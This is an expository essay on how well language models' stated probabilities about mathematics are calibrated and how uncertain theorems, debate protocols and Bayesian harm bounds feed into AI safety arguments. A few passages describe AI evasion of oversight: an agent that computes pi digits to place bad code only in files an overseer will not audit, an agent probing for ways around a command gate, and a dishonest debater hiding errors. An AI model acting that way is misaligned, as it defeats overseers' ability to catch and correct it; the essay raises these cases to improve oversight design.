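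## How well language models judge their own mathematics

A developer who can't get a proof about a system can ask a language model for the probability that the claim is true. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model's answer is just more text, because models learn how people talk about confidence without learning how often those people are right. This is a reason to distrust the number, but it can still be informative. Whether a stated 0.8 can serve as a credence depends on how often the claims given 0.8 turn out to be true.

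### A hundred conjectures chosen by the model

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model judges its own mathematics on open problems in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. In August 2026, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures, 50 obscure and 50 moderately well known, each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two working sessions. The model stated a probability for each, and over the next three weeks copies of it tried to prove or refute all 100.

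An audit removed 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two that the model had found while preparing the list. Three had no clear true-or-false statement, and two lacked a condition that the original problem required. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its average forecast was 0.617, equivalent to expecting about 54 solutions.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
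| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts were far too high in every band, but the share of problems solved mostly rose with the forecast. A separate score measures each property.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the model solves the problem and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who thinks her chance is 10% expects a score of 0.09 if she says so, and 0.34 if she says 60%.

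The model's Brier score was 0.351. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, and always forecasting the true success rate, 9/87, would have scored 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.093. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but forecasting any fixed probability below 0.61 all 87 times would still have beaten the model's forecasts.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the forecasts rank solved problems above unsolved ones. Pairing each of the nine solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the solved problem had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half. The model scored 0.714, where random forecasts give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every forecast would not change this score, so it is not evidence that the probabilities are well calibrated.

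The ranking could still save money. Of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75, four were solved (23.5%), compared with 7.1% of the other 70. Someone who could afford only 17 attempts would have done better to choose the problems with the highest forecasts.

### How much nine successes can show

The overconfidence is too large to be due to chance. Khaitan and colleagues give a 95% range of 5.5% to 18.5% for the success rate, far below the confidence of 62%.

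The ranking result is much weaker. A standard approximation puts the 95% range for the AUROC at roughly 0.52 to 0.91, and even that assumes the problems were independent, which they weren't. One compactness argument settled two of the nine and one normal-form analysis settled three, so the nine solutions contain only about six separate ideas.

The request for exactly 100 problems better explains the overconfidence than the model's freedom to pick them. A model that knew of only 15 suitable conjectures would have had to inflate its forecasts to fill the list, and nearly half of the 87 forecasts lie between 0.50 and 0.59. A model picking the most promising-looking problems will include some that only look promising, but calibrated forecasts should come true at their stated rate however the problems were chosen. We also can't tell from the study how the model behaves when it thinks its chance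 is 5%, which is probably the more common case for open problems.

The budget wasn't fixed either. The model chose conjectures it expected to resolve in one or two sessions, but then worked on the list for almost three weeks, with parallel copies and web searches. A strict limit of two sessions could only have reduced the number of solutions, so the loose budget probably makes the model look better calibrated than it was.

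The forecasts also give only the probability that the model will find a proof or a refutation, not the probability that the conjecture is true. A forecast of 0.85 is compatible with being quite unsure whether the conjecture is true, since a counterexample would count as a success. The 78 failures don't show that those conjectures can't be settled, and other people settled three of them after the forecasts.

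Khaitan and colleagues noticed that when the model gave a high forecast, it had typically mistaken a plausible reduction for a proof. It reduced the only problem it forecast at 0.90 to a family of inequalities that it couldn't establish, and another, forecast at 0.85, to the signs of two explicit quantities. Reducing a problem to something that looks routine is real progress, but human mathematicians also tend to announce results too early at that stage.

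Models show similar overconfidence outside mathematics. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built on four models looked for patterns in simulated market data and stated the probability that their forecasting model would beat a simple benchmark. When they reported a positive finding, their average stated probabilities were 54% to 69%, but their forecasting models beat the benchmark 8% to 48% of the time. The stated probabilities added almost no information beyond the agents' yes-or-no answers, so the ranking signal in the conjecture study may not carry over to other tasks.

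### Two correct answers to the wrong question

The two problems with missing conditions are the hardest cases to score. In one conjecture, every solution of an equation must be quadratic if the solution meets a completeness condition and a parameter *a* takes certain values. The study's wording allowed *a* = 0, which turns the equation into 0 = 0. Every function then solves it, and the model gave a simple non-quadratic example. The other conjecture concerns generalised surfaces built from layers. The original requires each layer to count a whole number of times. The study's version left this out, and the model's counterexample used layers that count a fractional number of times.

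Lean accepted both refutations, and so did an automated check that translated each Lean statement back into English and compared it with the source. Khaitan and colleagues found that the answers were correct for the questions as written but useless for the problems mathematicians had asked, and removed both from the main analysis.

How the two disputed cases are counted affects the AUROC more than the Brier score. On the 92 problems that were open when the model made its forecasts, counting both cases as failures gives a Brier score of 0.350 and an AUROC of 0.718. Counting them as successes barely changes the Brier score, to 0.347, but lowers the AUROC to 0.660, because the model had given them probabilities of only 0.65 and 0.50. That drop is more than a quarter of the original gap between the AUROC and 0.5, the value expected by chance.

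The right way to score the forecast depends on whether it was about resolving the statement as written or the conjecture that was intended. The model twice resolved the statement it was given, but not the intended conjecture. An overseer who wants a credence for a safety claim nearly always needs a forecast about the intended claim, and has to specify this before the model makes the forecast.

### Judging statements and finished proofs

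A safety argument more often needs a credence that a statement is true or that a given proof is correct. Most of the evidence on these questions consists of verdicts without probabilities.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test called BrokenArXiv. Its makers take a result from the abstract of a recent paper, change it so that it must be false if the original is true, and ask a model to prove it. They count how often the model tries. Trying to prove a false statement is a serious failure, but a request for a proof suggests that the statement is true, and a model that attempts one might have given the statement a low probability if asked.

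In *MathlibLemma* (2026), GPT-5.1 proposed lemmas missing from Lean's mathematical library and judged which of them were true. An examination of rejected lemmas found that only 54% were false, so someone who sees such a rejection should be only slightly more than half confident that the lemma is false. The rejection may still be informative. If only 10% of all the proposals were false, for example, a rejection would raise the probability that a lemma is false from 10% to 54%.

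Acceptances of whole proofs may be more reliable. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to prove 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, and accepted a proof only if at least two of three GPT-5.5 judges passed it. One of the researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. That is encouraging, but ten out of ten is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. GPT-5.5 had also written those ten proofs, so on harder problems it might miss its own errors when judging.

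### Calibrated but incoherent, and the reverse

Calibration compares probabilities with outcomes, whereas coherence compares them with one another. A model can have either without the other.

Suppose a model answers the questions "Is it true?" and "Is it false?" about each of 100 conjectures, in separate conversations, and 50 of the conjectures are true. It answers the first question with a probability of 1 for every true conjecture and 0 for every false one, but always answers the second with 0.5. Both sets of answers are calibrated, the second because half of the conjectures are false. But the two answers about any one conjecture add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1, so a bookmaker could profit from the model on every conjecture.

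Suppose the model gives 0.9 to "true" and 0.1 to "false" for all 100. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the model passes this check, but its 90% answers are right only half the time.

In mathematics, the second example works only because real tests of coherence check a few simple relations, such as the one between a statement and its negation. Full coherence would rule the example out, because it would require certainty about every theorem, which no program can achieve.

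### Betting against a model

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in various ranges, one question per conversation. In one example, a model gave 0.4000 to a range just below zero, 0.3833 to the range just above it, and 0.8167 to the two together, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who splits a dollar equally among three bets, buying each part and selling the whole, gains a third of the difference, or 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

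Across the models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Their Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

Incoherence depended heavily on the prompt. With GPT-OSS-120B, some irrelevant remarks, such as a gut feeling of "around 70%" from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting, raised incoherence about tenfold. Asking all 14 questions at once almost eliminated it. Averaging five repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time.

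Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast on questions about future events. In almost every setting they tested, more than half of the sets of answers from separate conversations allowed a Dutch book. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. This improvement doesn't necessarily mean the answers are more accurate, because a model with its earlier answer of 0.7 in context can get 0.3 for the negation by subtraction, even if 0.7 is badly wrong.

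A model may not have a single credence to test. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) obtained probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B in two ways, from the likelihood that its next word would be "yes" and from a percentage it wrote out. They asked separately whether a label applied to a text and whether it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.293 with the first method and 0.122 with the second. For Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, it was off by 0.064. With the first method, Qwen leaned towards "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Any claim about a model's credence therefore needs to specify how the model was asked.

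None of these tests used mathematical questions, and Andrews and Sarkar say that their results give no direct evidence about other domains. We shouldn't assume that errors in mathematics would be the same size, but they would probably be of the same kind. If a model's answers about a stock in separate conversations are inconsistent, there is no obvious reason to expect its answers about a lemma and its negation to be more consistent. It is obvious that two neighbouring ranges make up a larger one, but many relations between mathematical claims are themselves hard theorems, so a fair test in mathematics would use only relations the model can recognise at once.

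### Bounds without an answer key

Open conjectures have no answer key, so nobody can check calibration on them directly. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, shows that logical relations alone can sometimes prove that a model is miscalibrated by at least a certain amount. The simplest case goes like this:

1. Ask a model separately whether each of many conjectures is true and whether it is false.
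2. If both sets of answers are calibrated, the average answer to the first question equals the share of true conjectures, and the average answer to the second equals the share of false ones.
3. These shares add up to 1, so the two averages must too.
4. Suppose the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2. Then the two averages are wrong by at least 0.2 between them, or 0.1 per question, whichever conjectures are true.

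In Kato's general method, a bettor may vary the stakes with the model's answers and counts only the profit guaranteed in the worst case. He applied it to four systems that sorted news stories and encyclopedia entries into topics. All seven main tests gave a positive lower bound on the average calibration error, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. Estimates of this error made with the correct topics were higher in every case, as they should be if the bounds hold.

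A bound like this doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the example, it might be the 0.8 or the 0.4. A bound of zero doesn't show that a model is well calibrated, either. If GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had given an average of 0.617 to "I will solve it" and 0.383 to "I won't", it would have passed the simple test despite a calibration error of 0.51.

### Training for better probabilities

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards only a correct final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. Calibration improved without a loss of accuracy. The method needs many questions with checkable answers, and open conjectures provide very few.

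Coherence can be measured without knowing the correct answers, so a model can be trained for it alone. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained small models against a bettor that looked for guaranteed profits. The profit available from a statement and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended in uninformative answers. A model that answers 0.5 to everything gives such a bettor no guaranteed profit. Adding a calibration term to the training fixed this in the smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, the most coherent model was also almost completely certain about most questions, so part of its coherence came from overconfidence. These models are far smaller than any that people use for research mathematics.

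### Correcting a stated 0.8

Someone with a record of a model's past forecasts can also correct its numbers without changing the model. A common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the logarithm of the odds by a positive constant chosen using earlier cases. For example, a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and halving the logarithm gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. But no such constant can move a forecast from above 0.5 to below it, so temperature scaling can't fix the conjecture forecasts, which were all at least 0.5 while the success rate was 0.10.

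Dividing the stated odds by 16 makes the forecasts for the 87 problems add up to about nine, the number solved. Odds of 4 to 1 become 1 to 4, so a stated 0.8 becomes 0.20. The ranking stays the same, and the Brier score falls from 0.351 to about 0.087. Most of the gain comes from lowering the forecasts in general, since forecasting the overall success rate for every problem would have scored 0.093.

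Another approach is to look only at similar forecasts. The model solved three of the eight problems in the band from 0.80 to 0.89, which suggests a probability of 0.375. One more success would have made it 0.50, and one fewer 0.25. The 95% range, by the method Khaitan and colleagues used for the whole set, is 0.14 to 0.69. She would need about 90 forecasts in this band to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points.

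She can combine the two kinds of evidence by treating the overall rate of about 10% as one success in ten earlier attempts. Adding the band's three successes in eight attempts gives four in 18, or 22%.

| Method | Corrected value of a stated 0.8 |
| --- | --- |
| Take it at face value | 0.80 |
| Success rate in the band from 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Band combined with ten imagined cases at the overall rate | 0.22 |
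| Odds divided by 16, fitted to all 87 forecasts | 0.20 |
| Overall success rate | 0.10 |

Choosing a weight of ten cases is a judgement. A weight of two would give 0.32, and a weight of 50 would give 0.14. A sensible reader of this record might use anything from about 0.15 to 0.4, but hardly 0.8.

All of these corrections assume that the next forecast resembles the earlier ones. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns about a similar misreading of its method, whose error guarantee covers only the answers it accepts and only under stated assumptions about the data. The earlier forecasts provide no track record for a stated 0.8 from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra about a problem in number theory, or from its successor about geometric analysis. They also provide none for a stated 0.8 that a conjecture is true, because all 87 forecasts were about solving one.

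## Relying on an uncertain theorem in a safety argument

A corrected forecast or a checked proof gives a credence in one mathematical claim, but a safety argument usually depends on other claims too. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage its servers. Every command from the agent goes through a small program called the gate. Somebody has proved that the gate never passes a command that deletes the last backup of a file, and the company concludes that the agent can't destroy its data.

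### Three ways for the argument to fail

The company's argument can fail in three places:

- The theorem may be false because its proof contains a mistake.
- The formal statement may not say what the company needs. For example, it may define "delete" so that overwriting a backup with zeros doesn't count.
- The theorem's assumptions may fail on the real servers. After an update, some commands may no longer go through the gate.

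Suppose an engineer gives credence 0.99 to the theorem, 0.9 to the statement and 0.8 to the assumptions. If the three are independent, the argument works with probability 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.71.

A researcher may have no reason to think that errors in a theorem, in her statement of it and in the assumptions she applies it under are independent. If their probabilities are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, the chance of at least one error is at most their sum, 0.31, so the argument works with probability at least 0.69. That probability is also at most 0.8, because the argument can't be more likely to work than its weakest part. A hurried team may make several kinds of mistake at once, which would put the true figure above the 0.71 that independence gives. She can avoid assuming independence by estimating how likely the statement is to be right if the theorem is true, and how likely the assumptions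 are to hold if both are fine. Multiplying these two credences by her credence in the theorem gives the exact probability that all three parts hold.

| What the company does | Credence that the argument works |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing more | 0.713 |
| Has Lean check the proof (theorem 0.9999) | 0.720 |
| Has an expert review the statement (statement 0.99) | 0.784 |
| Tests the real servers (assumptions 0.95) | 0.846 |
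| All three | 0.940 |

Formal checking removes nearly all doubt about the theorem but adds less than one percentage point to the total. Browning and colleagues found mistakes in 22% of formal statements they had already reviewed by hand, so the credence of 0.9 in the statement isn't unusually low.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the same problem in reports about possible catastrophes. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that figure holds only if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. The paper cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every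 journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower an estimate, which was one problem with Hume's endless corrections. But when the estimate is one in a billion, doubt is likely to raise it, because almost any other probability is higher.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second, independent argument. For example, the company could keep copies on a disk that the agent's machines can't write to. If this safeguard also has a 71% chance of working, and fails independently of the gate, the chance that both fail is 0.287², or about 8%. With the gate alone, the argument has a 28% chance of failing even if the proof is perfect.

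### One lemma in a hundred places

Suppose the proof about the gate uses an unproved lemma in 100 places, and the engineer is 98% confident of the lemma. If she counts each use as a separate risk, she gets a confidence of 0.98^100, or about 13%. This is wrong because the lemma is either true in all 100 places or false in all of them. The lemma contributes 2% to the risk, however often the proof uses it.

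Mistakes in applying the lemma are a separate risk. If each use has a one-in-a-thousand chance of violating the lemma's conditions, all 100 uses are correct with probability 0.90, and her credence in the theorem should be 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.89. Lean can check every use while taking the lemma as an assumption, which would bring her credence back to 0.98. To raise it further, she needs better evidence for the lemma.

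A shared lemma also weakens backup safeguards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n times, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in n² times. For n = 1,000, this is one in a million. But if both components depend on the same lemma, which has a 98% chance of being true, and both fail whenever it is false, the chance that they fail together is at least 2%.

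### How confident is confident enough?

Let B be the benefit of switching the agent on if it is safe, C the cost if it is not, and p the credence that it is safe. Leaving it off counts as zero. Switching it on has a positive expected value if

pB − (1 − p)C > 0, which means p > C/(C + B).

If the loss from an error equals the benefit, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

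The engineer's 0.71 is far below this threshold, but it is only her credence that the argument works. The data could still be safe if the gate fails, because the agent might leave the backups alone. To reach the threshold, she needs the total chance of a loss to be below 1 in 1,001. The argument has a 28.7% chance of failing, so the chance of a loss in that case must be below about 1 in 290. Without the argument, the other safeguards would have to keep the chance of a loss below about 1 in 1,000. An argument that is 71% likely to work therefore lets them allow only about three and a half times as much risk.

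For the argument to reach 0.999 by itself, each of its three parts would need to have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing. A proof checker can provide that much confidence in the theorem, but few claims about how people will maintain a set of servers deserve it.

All these credences are rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that rough estimates are normal in risk management and unavoidable when a choice has to be made. One objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that if tiny probabilities matter, a terrible enough imagined disaster could rule out almost anything. The essay replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, but this doesn't help someone whose estimate really is tiny. She should also check whether leaving the system off is as safe as the formula assumes, because a tired human administrator can delete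 backups too.

### When a proof is worth its price

A proof has value for a decision only if it could change the decision. Suppose switching the agent on would gain $1 million if it is safe and lose $1 billion if it isn't, and its safety depends entirely on one theorem with credence p.

Without an answer, the engineer would leave the agent off if p is below the threshold of 0.999. A perfect answer would let her switch it on whenever the theorem is true, so the answer is worth p × $1 million. If p is above the threshold, she would switch the agent on without an answer. A perfect answer would then help only by stopping her when the theorem is false, so it is worth (1 − p) × $1 billion.

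| Credence in the theorem | Decision without an answer | Value of a perfect answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Off | $500,000 |
| 0.99 | Off | $990,000 |
| 0.9999 | On | $100,000 |
| 0.999999 | On | $1,000 |

An answer is worth most near the threshold. A search with a 40% chance of settling the question is worth 40% as much.

In the gate example, a proof alone may be worth nothing. It raises the credence in the argument from 0.71 to 0.72, and the agent stays off unless other safeguards help bring the total risk below the threshold. The company should pay for the proof only as part of a plan that could achieve this.

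The proof may be the cheapest part of such a plan. Adamczewski's models settled many little-studied conjectures for at most $200 each. If a claim about a small program is as easy to prove, the company can try to prove it first and spend most of its budget on checking whether the statement and its assumptions match the real servers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Each component corresponds to one of the engineer's three risks. The verifier can accept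 a false theorem, the specification can misstate which effects are acceptable, and the world model can contain false assumptions.

The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate with enough computation, rather than a proof that nothing can go wrong. But the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is very hard to do for a system that acts freely in the world.

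Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI's testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The bridges are good evidence that theory improves safety, but weaker evidence for relying on proof, because engineers also test materials and build in large safety margins.

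*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, considers two critiques the most substantive. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, since developers still have to show that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time directly working out what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats.

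Moving the problem can still be useful if the new problem is easier. A proof about a firewall relies on a world model that mainly describes software and network messages, which people can specify fairly completely. A proof that no human comes to harm would need a world model that describes human bodies and behaviour, and would leave most of the original doubt in place.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once under their formal definitions. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. These definitions are strict, so the result doesn't rule out a useful system that sometimes declines to answer.

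Work on guaranteed safe AI has become more practical. Dalrymple led a programme on it at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that he cancelled a plan to fund specialised machine-learning systems because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the needed abilities soon. In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, confirmed in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

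The programme had also hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks timely agreement is less likely, and the first applications will be in cybersecurity. The method has worked there on a small scale. seL4, a formally verified operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers while running on a crewed helicopter. Ammann accepts part of the critics' point, writing that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to audit carefully.

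### Bounds from the most worrying plausible theory

A developer who can't settle on one world model can spread her credence over several. The obvious estimate of the risk is the average over all of them, but the true theory may be an unlikely-looking one that predicts much more harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible:

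1. Rank the theories by their credence, given the evidence so far.
2. Keep each theory whose credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives.

They prove that if α is less than δ times the initial credence in the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this figure is never below the true probability of harm. The result holds even if the data changes over time, but the true theory must be on the list from the start.

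Suppose the engineer has three theories about what happens if the agent gets a certain permission.

| Theory | Credence | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent is careful | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| The agent is sometimes careless | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| The agent looks for ways around the gate | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm is 0.0086. With α = 0.05, she drops the theory that the agent looks for ways around the gate, and the bound is 0.01. With α = 0.005, she keeps that theory, and the bound is 0.5. To have 95% confidence in the bound with α = 0.005, her prior credence in the true theory must have been above 10%. If it were one in a million, α would have to be below 5 in 100 million, and the bound would include many far-fetched theories.

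Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that "explodes" if a payout is too large. With a small α, the method blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. With values in between, it did about as well as using the average. With larger values of α, the method still overestimated the risk of most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true risk of 50%, where an underestimate matters most.

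The proof also assumes that someone can work out what each theory predicts. If one theory implies that the gate has a flaw but nobody has derived this, the calculated risk will be too low. Bengio and colleagues list approximation errors among their open problems, along with the danger that an agent learns to exploit them.

LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio now leads research, is developing a system called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, which learns to estimate the probability of statements and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. It is supposed to treat a claim in its training data as evidence that someone made the claim, not as a fact. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the Predictor could become more confident of a conjecture by judging the steps of a proof sketch, much as a heuristic estimator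 uses arguments short of proof.

They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, under assumptions about how training works and how rare such Predictors are. The theorem measures danger by the ideal Bayesian credences, not by what would actually happen, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse. They also give requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, but not a finished method for doing so. As with the gate, the mathematics may well be the most secure part of the argument.

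LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale, so the main test of those assumptions has yet to happen.

### Putting probabilities on the parts of an argument

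A person may have to judge an argument too long for her to check. In a *debate*, one AI system breaks a claim into smaller claims, another challenges one of them, and they repeat this until the disputed point is simple enough for her to decide.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding the error. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and the debater claims it is prime. He divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. His opponent can use the Miller-Rabin test to see that at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither of them can find out which.

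*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the opponent, called the *estimator*, can express this uncertainty. The *prover* splits a claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability. The prover then picks one part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller claims, and human judgement decides the last round. The prover gets a larger reward for exposing a larger error and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

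If exactly one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. The claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If he hides the error again in the next round, the estimate will be off by about 0.01, so he gains almost nothing.

The estimator could abuse this freedom by giving low probabilities to the parts of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the honest prover's argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most do is 4-stable, because at least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps is only 1,000-stable, because the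 errors could fall in different steps and their probabilities would then add up.

An honest prover with a stable argument can provably always earn a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With five levels, this minimum is about 1/4,000 for ρ = 4 and 1/1,000,000 for ρ = 10. For a very unstable argument, the reward is too small to be useful in training.

Stability matters only for getting true claims accepted. Without it, an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation. That multiple grows very fast with the number of parts in a claim, so each claim can have only a few parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for less precise ones.

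The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because the definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the six researchers found and corrected the error. The acknowledgements in the July 2026 revision also credit the proof assistant Lean with exposing gaps in one researcher's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

The method is still a theoretical proposal. The revision recommends experiments with language models but doesn't report any. The method's guarantees hold on average, not for every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a safety argument based on debate still has many gaps, such as the problem of systematic errors in human judgement.

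### A digit the other side may have computed

The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't do better on average with his own computing power. The same test applies to a bet on a digit of pi.

Suppose a stranger offers to sell the engineer, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $10 if the billionth decimal digit of pi is a 7. She hasn't computed the digit, so her credence in a 7 is 10% and the ticket seems to be worth $1. But a laptop can compute the digit within minutes, and if the stranger has computed it, he will offer the ticket only when the digit isn't a 7. If her credence that he knows the digit was k before the offer, her credence in a 7 after the offer should be 0.1(1 − k)/(1 − 0.1k).

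| Credence that he has computed the digit | Credence in a 7 after the offer | Value of the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | $1.00 |
| 0.11 | 9% | $0.90 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | $0.53 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | $0.11 |

She should refuse if she thinks there is more than an 11% chance that he knows. Her 10% was reasonable before the offer, but the offer is evidence about the digit. She could also ask him to set his price first and then choose the digit herself or with a die.

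An overseer can make the same mistake even when no money is involved. Suppose she inspects file number n whenever the nth digit of pi is a 7. She expects to inspect a tenth of the files and catch a tenth of any bad ones. An agent that knows the rule can compute the digits and put bad code only in files she won't inspect, so she catches none. Since her plan depends on the agent not knowing digits it could compute, she should assume it knows them and choose the files with a secret physical source of randomness.

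### A bargain settled by a logical coin

An agent may also have to choose a policy before it can compute a digit of pi and carry the policy out afterwards. In the *counterfactual mugging* thought experiment, a very reliable predictor named Omega looks at a distant digit of pi, which serves as a *logical coin*. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

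Before computing the digit, the agent gives each outcome a credence of 0.5. A policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But once the agent works out that the digit is even, paying just loses $100.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a version by Wei Dai in which the agent can compute the digit after the offer but must choose its decision algorithm earlier. If the agent is unsure of the digit when it chooses, it probably wants an algorithm that pays, even when it later sees a proof that the digit is even. Decision theorists call such an agent *updateless*, because it sticks to the policy that looked best before it learned the outcome.

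*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asks whether the agent should still pay if Omega replaces the digit of pi with something obvious, such as the number 0. Paying on the grounds that 0 might have been odd seems absurd. A defender of paying in the pi case can answer that the agent was never unsure about 0. But the right policy then depends on how much mathematics the agent knew when it chose its algorithm, and nobody has a clear rule for how much knowledge to assume.

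A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the bargain isn't well defined if the agent checks the digit. A real coin could have landed the other way, but if the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd, so it is unclear what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. Omega could instead predict what the agent would do if someone told it the wrong digit and stopped it from checking. That question is clearer, but different versions of the prediction may give different answers, so the agent needs to know which one Omega uses.

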